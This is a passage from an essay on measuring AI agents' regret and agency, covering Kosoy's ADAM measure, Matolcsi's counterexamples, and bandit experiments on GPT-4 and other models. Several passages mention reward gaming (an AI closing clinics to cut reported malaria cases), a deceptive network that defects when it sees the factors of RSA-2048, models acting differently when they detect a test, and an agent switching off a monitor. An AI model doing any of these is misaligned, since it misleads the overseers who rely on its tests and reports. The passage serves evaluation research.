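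Someone also has to establish that the agent is competent. Watching the robot win its bets would be good evidence, but anyone watching could count how often the door opened without studying the robot. The procedure is most useful when people have other reasons to trust an agent's competence and want to know what it has learned about a place they don't understand.

### Kosoy's measure of agency

The theorem about world models applies to agents that pursue whatever goal we give them. Kosoy also wants a way to tell whether a system has a goal of its own, and what that goal is. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, which is roughly a policy's expected reward under AIXI's prior. A policy's score depends heavily on the programming language that defines the prior. The measure also fixes the reward in advance, so we can't use it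 to find out what a system is trying to do.

Her alternative is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. It looks for a goal and a prior under which the policy does well, and subtracts the number of bits needed to describe them. One can write the idea as

$$\alpha(\pi)=\max_{U,M}\left(\min_{\pi':\,V_{U,M}(\pi')\ge V_{U,M}(\pi)}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U,M)\right).$$

Here $U$ is a utility function, $M$ is a universal computer that defines a simplicity prior, and $V_{U,M}(\pi)$ is the expected utility of $\pi$ under that prior. $K$ is the length of the shortest description, so the first term is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as $\pi$, and the second is the length of the shortest description of the goal and the prior.

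Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and no program shorter than 700 bits does as well under some goal and prior that together take 100 bits. This interpretation scores 600 (700 minus 100). A contrived goal that rewards exactly what the policy does would take about 1,000 bits to describe, because it has to contain the policy, so it scores about zero. ADAM is thus Kosoy's answer to the problem that any behaviour is optimal for some goal. A stone's policy of doing nothing has a very short description, so it scores low under any interpretation.

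Theorists have proved that AIXI's score on this measure is infinite, because no computable policy does as well. They have also proved that a computable policy can't score more than about the length of its own description, because it does as well as itself. Kosoy therefore interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. Two other proven results are that for any finite score, some computable policy scores higher, and that changing the reference programming language changes a score by at most a constant.

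Nobody can compute this score for a real system. Finding the first term requires knowing how well every shorter program does, and some of those programs never stop. The expected utility uses AIXI's prior, which is uncomputable too, and the maximum covers infinitely many goals. We can get an upper bound by compressing a network, but we have no general way to show that a shorter program couldn't do as well.

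The measure can also give the wrong answer. A chess program that searches every continuation to the end of the game would play perfectly and might take only a few thousand bits to write, although it would need longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. For the goal of winning at chess, the first term is then at most a few thousand bits, even for a strong engine with millions of learned weights. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* made the general objection that explicit optimisers have short descriptions, so a very agentic program may have a low score. Kosoy agreed that this was important and called the version without limits on computation "only a toy model". A realistic version would count running time, and she would like to base it on the frugal universal prior. Measuring agency this way therefore depends on the same missing prior as explaining deep learning or building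 a new algorithm.

Even with a perfect score for every policy, the goal might not be unique. A simple counterexample refuted Kosoy's conjecture that an ideal agent's behaviour largely determines its utility function. Setting the utility function to zero after some action the agent never takes leaves the agent optimal, so its behaviour can't distinguish the two functions. This would matter for an AI that inferred a person's goals and then pursued them with more power, because it might consider actions the person never would. Kosoy thinks a weaker version of the conjecture may be true.

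### A policy that passes and then fails

A theorem about low regret covers only the environments in its class. Matolcsi shows how badly a policy can do outside it. In Matolcsi's example, an agent chooses each round between a good action and a bad one that loses it an extra point, then observes a 0 or a 1, which its actions don't affect. The hypothesis class contains only bandits, so the agent expects the observations to behave like flips of a coin, possibly a biased one.

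Consider a policy that plays the bad action as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and switches permanently to the good action after the first deviation. Against a fair coin, it certainly plays the bad action in the first round. It plays it in the second round with probability 1/2, in the third with probability 1/4, and so on. On average, it loses

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots=2$$

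points in total, however long the game lasts. The most damaging bias, about 73 per cent zeros, raises this only to about 2.2 points. Over a million rounds, the policy has almost no regret per round in any environment in its class. But if the observations really alternate, it plays the bad action forever.

Adding random noise to the alternating world wouldn't necessarily help, because a policy can be designed to tolerate small deviations from the pattern and still almost never mistake a coin for it. A broader class of environments helps with this pattern but not with others. If the agent also prepares for every environment with finitely many hidden states in which it can get from any state to any other, the class includes the alternating world. But the policy could instead fail when the observation is 1 in exactly those rounds whose number has no square factor greater than 1, such as 5, 6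 and 7 but not 8 or 9. This rule is simple, yet in every environment in the class, the chance that the sequence continues to follow it shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows.

Matolcsi feels the alternating example is contrived and wonders why anyone would get an agent that fails this way. He thinks research on which agents training tends to select might explain why we wouldn't. But that explanation would be a theory of what training produces, and regret was used as a standard to avoid needing such a theory.

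The example is less contrived as a model of deception. Hubinger's deceptive network behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, which testers can't produce. Its failure adds almost no regret in the practice environments, for the same reason that the alternating policy does well against coins.

One could also require the agent to be Bayes-optimal. If the agent knows that its actions don't affect the observations, and gives every finite sequence a nonzero probability, a Bayes-optimal policy never plays the bad action, because switching would lower its expected loss. But suppose observations also carry rewards, and the agent isn't sure whether its actions affect them. Matolcsi imagines an environment that sends messages in Morse code, promising a long run of good observations if the agent plays the bad action until a certain round. When the good observations don't come, the environment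 sends another message with an apology and a new promise.

With some priors, the agent believes every new message enough to comply. If it loses 100 points by obeying and the promised reward is 20,000, a 1 per cent chance that the message is true is enough to justify obeying. A broken promise refutes only the hypothesis that that message was true. The Bayes-optimal agent can therefore waste a substantial part of its life obeying false messages, even though its hypothesis class is learnable.

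The prior in this example is unusual, and a preference for simple hypotheses may offer some protection. Kosoy cites a result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showing that a version of Solomonoff's method learns to predict the parts of a sequence that follow a computable rule, even when the whole sequence is uncomputable. One open direction she lists is extending such guarantees to agents that take actions.

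### What sets of probabilities add

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can rule out the alternating failure without listing every pattern. One such hypothesis could allow any sequence of observations but specify that the bad action always loses a point. An agent that always plays the good action is then guaranteed to lose nothing. This hypothesis allows the alternating world, where the failing policy loses a point every round. So every policy with low regret under this hypothesis plays the bad action only rarely, whether the observations alternate, follow the square-free numbers or form any other pattern.

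This works because the hypothesis specifies everything that matters for the choice. Suppose the agent loses two points for each unwelcome observation, as well as one point for the bad action, and that half the observations are unwelcome whatever the agent does. Under the hypothesis that anything can happen, the worst case is an unwelcome observation every round, so the good action guarantees only that the agent loses no more than two points a round. An agent that obeys false messages and always plays the bad action loses two points a round on average, one for its action and one for the observations. It has no regret by this standard, although it would lose one point less every round if it played the good action.

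With a more precise hypothesis in the class, the obedient agent's avoidable losses would count as regret. If the class includes "half the observations are unwelcome, whatever you do", the good action guarantees an average loss of one point, and the obedient agent has a regret of one point a round. The designers don't need a complete description of the world, but their class must contain a partial description precise enough to exclude the failure they worry about. Matolcsi suspects that useful infra-Bayesian hypotheses would also have to be infeasibly detailed. His example doesn't prove this, since a single loose hypothesis handles every pattern in the simpler game, but one is unlikely to be enough in the real world.

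### Will dangerous systems be close enough to the ideal?

Matolcsi's comparison with Napoleon was about AI systems that are far from any ideal, but he also doubts that highly optimised agents will reason in terms of the worst case. In the discussion of his review, a commenter argued that training would favour ordinary Bayesian agents, because worst-case reasoning does worse in an environment that isn't hostile. Matolcsi replied that no real agent can be fully Bayesian or fully infra-Bayesian, and that the two ideals should be compared by how clear a picture they give of a messy system. He said that infra-Bayesian hypotheses can be less detailed, but agreed that the worst-case rule is unnecessarily paranoid.

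Matolcsi reports that Kosoy expects we can still learn something about real systems by treating them as approximations of infra-Bayesian agents. Kosoy also argues that capable agents have some general guarantee that a theory could identify. Evolution selected humans for tasks such as gathering berries and escaping from lions, yet people can also write code and design rockets. This suggests that competence can extend far beyond the environments that produced it. It is evidence for some guarantee of low regret across many environments, but it doesn't favour the infra-Bayesian version over others.

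Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the property we want to infer. The theorem about world models tolerates imperfect agents, because the error grows gradually as the failure rate rises. Other properties can disappear as soon as an agent is slightly less than ideal. Suppose that, in a given environment, a situation comes up with probability $p$ under the agent's policy, and that from then on the agent does worse than the best possible policy by $D$. Its regret $R$ in that environment must satisfy

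$$pD\le R.$$

If an agent's regret is 2 points, it may lose as much as two million points in a situation that has a one-in-a-million probability. Low regret therefore constrains an agent's behavior much more in common situations than in rare ones, where an agent that is very close to the ideal on average may still do something the ideal agent never would.

Kosoy's supporters can respond by enlarging the class of environments. If it contains an environment where the rare situation is common, an agent with low regret in every environment must handle that situation well too. This is a good answer when the designers can at least partially describe the situation and the agent can recover from its early mistakes. It is less helpful for a failure that nobody has thought of.

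So Matolcsi's doubts count against using the ideal to predict what an AI will do, but much less against using it to grade one. An incoherent agent can still be graded, and will have high regret in some environments. The grade doesn't show how the agent thinks, and an agent with a poor grade could still be dangerous if, for instance, it fails at most tasks but is good at hacking.

### Competence at the wrong goal

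Evolution produced humans who are competent even in environments unlike those they evolved in, but they often use this competence for things evolution didn't select for, such as contraception. Regret measures how well an agent pursues a given goal, so an agent can have low regret while pursuing the wrong goal.

The usual theory makes this worse by defining reward in terms of what the agent observes. Kosoy points out that people also care about things they don't observe directly, such as how many people suffer from malaria. Suppose a health agency rewards an AI whenever the number of reported cases falls. The AI could then have almost no regret by closing the clinics that report cases. The agency could instead base the reward on the expected number of real cases, given the AI's observations. But this averages over many possible worlds, and Kosoy notes that a guarantee about the average need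 not hold in the actual one.

The agents that Richens and colleagues study accept any goal up to a certain depth, so an agent with a low failure rate is as reliable at harmful goals as at harmless ones. If the environment contains a monitoring system, such an agent can switch it off on request almost as reliably as any agent could. A lower failure rate therefore makes the agent more useful to whoever controls it, including a criminal.

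Low regret in a test also doesn't show that an agent cares about the reward, since a deceptive agent may earn it just to pass. Testers see only the part of the policy that their tests bring out. If ADAM were computable, it could in principle help expose such an agent, because it depends on the whole policy, including what the agent would do after the tests end.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy proposes a separate criterion for alignment. An AI is approximately aligned if it approximately maximises the user's expected utility, calculated using the user's beliefs. If designers could write down the user's utility function, they could use it as the reward, and low regret would be evidence of alignment as well as competence. They can't do this today, so her protocol has the AI infer the function from the user.

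Kosoy argues that using the user's beliefs still lets the AI form better ones, because it can start from the same beliefs and then learn from more evidence. If its initial beliefs differ too much from the user's, it may settle on a hypothesis that the user would have rejected, and that hypothesis could describe a hostile agent. An AI can therefore have exactly the user's goals, do well by its own prior, and still act in a way that the user would consider catastrophic.

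## Measuring trained agents against the standard

To grade a trained agent by its regret, testers have to specify which environments it will face and how they will score the results. They also have to know how well the best policy would do in each environment, and run the agent enough times to distinguish skill from luck. This is easy with slot machines. The testers set the odds, so they know that the best policy always plays the better machine, and they can count how often the agent plays the other one.

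An ordinary benchmark score doesn't measure regret, because it leaves out how much better the agent could have done. An agent that completes 70 per cent of a set of tasks has no regret if the other 30 per cent are impossible, but an average regret of 0.3 per task if they are all possible. A score near the maximum is more informative, because an agent that completes 97 per cent of the tasks can't have an average regret above 0.03. Even a perfect agent would complete only 3 per cent more. But the agent could still fail every time in one kind of environment that makes up 3 per cent of the benchmark. The score also leaves out any harm the agent does, unless the testers count it as a loss.

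The result also depends on who counts as the best player. Suppose the chance of winning on each of two machines is a random number between 0 and 1. A player who knows both numbers wins the first pull two thirds of the time on average, while a player who knows neither wins half the time. Even a Bayes-optimal player therefore starts with an average regret of one sixth, which no learner can avoid. A learner can still match the Bayes-optimal player, and testers who know the prior can check whether it does.

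### Networks trained on a known prior

DeepMind researchers made this check in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020). They used gradient descent to train recurrent networks, which carry memory between steps, on 14 tasks whose Bayes-optimal solutions they could compute. Ten were prediction tasks, and in the other four the network played two slot machines. Each episode lasted 20 steps and began with new odds drawn from a fixed prior.

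In one task, the network predicted flips of a coin whose bias was equally likely to take any value. After three heads and a tail, the Bayes-optimal probability of heads is 4/6. In another task, the prior favoured coins that rarely land heads, so the same four flips give 4/10. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks for each task without giving them the rules for calculating these probabilities. In 500 test episodes, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent.

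The researchers also compared how the two kinds of agent work inside. They trained one network to translate the trained agent's memory into the Bayesian agent's running totals, and another to do the reverse. The Bayesian agent could imitate the trained one closely, but the trained agent imitated the Bayesian one less accurately. This is probably because the trained agents kept details that don't matter, such as the order of the coin flips.

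So gradient descent can produce an agent that meets a theoretical standard. But the researchers wrote the prior themselves and trained the slot-machine networks on it for 100 million steps. They note that the network must be able to represent the optimal policy and training must find it, and that either condition may fail in harder tasks. When they replaced the networks' memory with a short window of recent steps, performance fell sharply. Companies that train language models on text can't make the same comparison because they don't know what prior over decision problems the text implies.

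### GPT-4 and five buttons

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models explore without special training. In its main game, one of five buttons wins 60 per cent of the time and the others win 40 per cent, so each press of a worse button adds 0.2 to the expected regret. The prompt describes the game and gives the results so far. The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with up to 32 prompt designs, which differed in, for example, whether they hinted at exploring, summarised past results, or let the model reason before answering.

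Most configurations failed, usually by giving up on the best button. In five of ten runs with the basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed it in the last 50 of 100 rounds. The UCB rule did this in 2 per cent of runs. Extending the game to 500 rounds didn't help, as GPT-4 abandoned the best button in more than 60 per cent of 20 runs.

A greedy player, who tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average, fails in a similar way. If the best button loses its first press and another button wins, the best button's average stays at zero. The other button's average can fall but never reaches zero, so the player never presses the best button again. In about 35 per cent of games, this has already happened after the first five presses.

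Rewards alone would not have revealed the problem. On a scale where 0 means always pressing a worse button and 1 means always pressing the best, GPT-4's median score with the basic prompt was 0.63, while UCB's was 0.55. In some runs, GPT-4 had settled on the best button early and wasted few presses on exploring. Luck also typically moves a 100-round total by about five points, while the median totals of the greedy player and of Thompson sampling (a standard rule that plays each option with the probability that it is the best) differed by only 1.4. Telling them apart by reward would take roughly 100 runs of each, or more. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could do only 10 or 20 runs for most configurations, and the GPT-3.5 experiments alone took about 200,000 queries. They therefore counted how often a model abandoned the best button rather than relying on reward comparisons.

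Only one configuration succeeded in the main game. It combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's results and an instruction to reason first. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, it gave up on the best button about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the summary was replaced by a raw list of results. Yet its median score was 0.54, below the greedy player's 0.60. Even 200 rounds were too few for the benefits of exploring to show up in the median.

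### Losses that change over time

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, dropped the fixed odds. In each round the agent states a probability for each of two actions, then learns what both would have cost. Its regret is its expected loss minus the loss of the best single action in hindsight:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a \pi_t(a)\,\ell_t(a)\;-\;\min_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a),$$

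where $\pi_t(a)$ is the probability the agent gives to action $a$ in round $t$ and $\ell_t(a)$ is the cost of that action.

The models included GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama 3. In most of the random sequences, the sequences with a trend and the repeated games, their regret appeared to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$. One test fitted a curve of the form $T^{\beta}$ to the regret, where a $\beta$ below 1 suggests that the agent is learning. With uniformly random losses over 500 rounds, $\beta$ was 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.6 and 0.52 for two standard algorithms with regret bounds. If those trends continued, playing ten times as long would cut regret per round by 29 per cent for GPT-4o and by 60 per cent for the algorithm with a $\beta$ of 0.6.

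The other test checked whether the average regret fell in more than half of the rounds. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no principled way to confirm slow growth from a finite experiment, and their tests don't confirm it. An agent whose regret after $t$ rounds is $1+0.1t$ passes both, because its average regret falls every round and its fitted $\beta$ is below 1. But the average stays above 0.1, so the agent doesn't learn in the sense the theory requires.

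GPT-4 did badly in an adversarial game. After it stated its probabilities for two actions, the experimenters assigned a loss of 10 to the action it favoured and 0 to the other. An agent that gives its favourite action a probability of 80 per cent loses 8 a round on average. One of the two actions must carry the loss in at most half of the rounds, so always choosing that action would have lost no more than 5 a round on average. In this game, and in a noisy one where the better action alternated, the experimenters couldn't reject the hypothesis that GPT-4's regret grows in proportion to time.

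Regret in hindsight can be misleading when the environment reacts to the agent. Suppose an opponent charges for whichever action the agent favours, and the agent always gives the first action a probability of 51 per cent. The agent's expected loss is 5.1 a round. Its regret in hindsight is also 5.1 a round because the second action was free every time, even though the opponent would have charged for that action if the agent had favoured it. No policy can get its expected loss below 5 a round, so the agent's regret relative to the best policy is only 0.1 a round. A tester who used only the recorded losses would therefore rate a nearly optimal policy very poorly. Infra-Bayesian regret is also 0.1 a round if we treat the stated probabilities as the agent's action and let the opponent charge for either option.

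Park and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did much worse with a summary of past losses than with the full list when the sequence at first alternated. With the five buttons, GPT-4 had needed a summary to succeed. Each button's average and number of presses contain everything the player needs when the odds are fixed, but averaging hides an alternating pattern. Summarizing the history in a prompt can therefore lower regret in one class of environments and raise it in another.

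Language models aren't trained to minimise regret, but Park and colleagues trained other transformers to do so, and these learned to handle the two games GPT-4 had failed at. A developer who can simulate the relevant environments can therefore use gradient descent to train agents directly toward the standard.

### Newer models

Later work found some of the same failures. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often commit early to worse options when nobody tells them to explore. *TextBandit* (2025) tested four small models without letting them reason first. Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89.2 per cent of the time, but the larger Qwen3-8B did so only 37.5 per cent of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 31.6 and Phi-2 25.4. Size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem, although Qwen3-8B kept producing reasoning instead of a short answer, which may have affected its result. Regret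 also depends on how much worse the other options are, so these rates don't measure it. A model that chooses wrongly 10.8 per cent of the time loses about 0.002 a round if the options differ by 0.02, but 0.054 if they differ by 0.5.

Training on bandits changes the result. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) compares models that learn by imitating a rule such as UCB with models that learn from reward. The trained models reached regret comparable to UCB and Thompson sampling, and did well in games six times as long as those in training. It is less clear whether they learned to explore. The paper's subtitle refers to an "emergent exploitation bias", and its analysis compares the models with a greedy player because an agent can have low average regret even if it stops exploring too soon in some runs.

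In 2026, researchers still did not consider the classical rules beaten. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which tries to improve exploration without further training, uses UCB and Thompson sampling as upper-bound references. It explains that language models have to choose through text, so they can give malformed answers, which classical algorithms never do. Researchers studying exploration can reasonably set these errors aside, but a safety test should count them because a malformed command is as much the agent's doing as a badly chosen one.

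None of this is a proof. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) found only a few papers that give strong regret guarantees for systems combining language models with bandit algorithms, and their proofs often rely on simplifying assumptions about the environment or the language model.

GPT-4's failures in 2024 are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. A current model that recognises a bandit problem and can run code could write the UCB algorithm in a few lines. It would then pass the five-button test, but we still wouldn't know whether it explores well when nobody has described its problem as a choice between buttons.

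### Unfamiliar marbles

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) studied how trained networks choose when the probabilities or payoffs are unknown. They trained 20 networks to choose between urns of ten marbles, where a green marble earned a point, a red one lost a point and a white one earned nothing. The networks gave similar valuations of familiar urns, but their valuations differed for urns with colours absent from their training. The researchers then trained another network to choose using only the average and spread of the 20 valuations. Its training included blue marbles, new to the first 20 networks, and its final test used yellow marbles, new to all of them.

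The system avoided urns with many yellow marbles if blue marbles had lost a point in training, and sought yellow marbles out if blue ones had earned points. Grau-Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world, where the cautious agent picked up fewer unfamiliar marbles but also missed some of the green ones.

Infra-Bayesianism uses the same worst-case rule as the paper's formula for an ambiguity-averse agent. The networks were cautious or bold depending on how unfamiliar things had turned out for them before, so facing something unknown was not enough to make them adopt that rule. Even the cautious networks may not have been using it, since a Bayesian who believed that unfamiliar marbles usually lose would avoid them too.

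Offering an agent the earlier tickets on red and black would distinguish the two explanations. The infra-Bayesian agent pays at most 30 dollars for red and 55 for black. A Bayesian who cares only about expected winnings may also stop at 30 for red, but will then pay up to 70 for black. Neither Grau-Moya and colleagues nor the researchers who tested GPT-4 on buttons and changing losses ran this test, and their results don't confirm any prediction specific to infra-Bayesianism. With a language model, testers would have to disguise the urn, because the training data probably included descriptions of Ellsberg's experiment and the model could repeat people's answers.

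### Coherence without a given goal

In all these experiments, the researchers specify the agent's goal. In 2024, *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* proposed a test for agents whose goal is unknown. Because every policy is optimal for some reward function, the test measures how likely we would be to get the agent's policy by drawing a reward function at random and then picking a policy that is optimal for it, compared with drawing a policy at random.

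Suppose an agent lives in two rooms and at each step either stays or moves to the other room. There are four simple policies: go to the first room and stay there, go to the second and stay there, always stay put, and always move. Drawing a policy at random gives each a probability of one quarter. If each room has a random reward and the agent is patient, the best policy is to go to the better room and stay there. The first two policies then have a probability of one half each and count as coherent, while the other two have a probability of zero.

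Whether pacing back and forth counts as coherent depends on which rewards are allowed. If staying in each room and moving in each direction all have their own random rewards, always moving is optimal about 29 per cent of the time. Only a quarter of random policies always move, so pacing now counts as slightly coherent. Choosing a distribution over rewards plays the same role here as choosing a prior does for a Bayesian.

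The experiments on small decision processes looked at features such as how soon a policy settles into a loop. An agent whose goal is to be in a certain state tends to go there and stay, but the feature is less useful where a random policy is also likely to fall into a loop. A follow-up, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, trained classifiers to recognise coherent policies in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple environments for reinforcement learning. The classifiers had a low error, and they agreed with the researchers' intuitions about test policies unlike those in training. Unlike ADAM, the measure can be applied to a real agent, though a tiny one. But intuition was the only check on the test policies that differed from the training ones, and people's intuitions about a large language model's goals are much less reliable.

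### Hours in an open environment

Testers have no Bayes-optimal agent to compare with an agent that spends eight hours running a company's servers, but they can still show that its regret is large. If another agent in the same position would cause three fewer hours of downtime on average, the first agent's regret is at least three hours. An upper bound on regret is much harder to establish, because somebody would have to know how much downtime the best possible policy could avoid.

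Small games are therefore more useful for showing that an agent falls short of the standard than for showing that it meets it. If an agent abandons the best of five buttons in half its runs, a theorem about agents with low regret throughout a class that includes bandits doesn't apply to it, however it behaves elsewhere. But success with the buttons doesn't guarantee success with servers, where an action can have delayed effects and may be impossible to undo. Testers can restart a simulated company after the agent deletes the company's backups, but they have to score the deletion as a permanent loss, or the regret they measure will be far too low.

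Repeated testing also takes more agent time when tasks are long. To be 95 per cent confident that a disaster happens in fewer than one run in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without one. At eight hours each, that is 240,000 hours of agent time, or about 27 years, though many copies can run at once. Mikulik and colleagues expected most of their methods to scale to more complex agents, but thought the main difficulty would be generating histories that cover enough of what an agent might experience.

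The problem is worse if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, because two models that act identically in every test have the same measured regret, whatever they do afterwards. A game with five buttons and unknown odds is also a very obvious test. Even without deception, a model's behaviour can depend heavily on wording. Across the ten GPT-4 configurations in the main 100-round game, the share of runs that abandoned the best button ranged from zero to 70 per cent. Any class of environments for a language model therefore has to include different descriptions of the same problem.

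Testers could do better by hiding a problem with a known solution inside a longer job, where the agent would have less reason to suspect a test. While running the servers, for example, the agent might repeatedly have to choose among five suppliers whose failure rates the testers have set. The testers could then calculate its regret on those choices, but they would still have only a score for the rest of the job.
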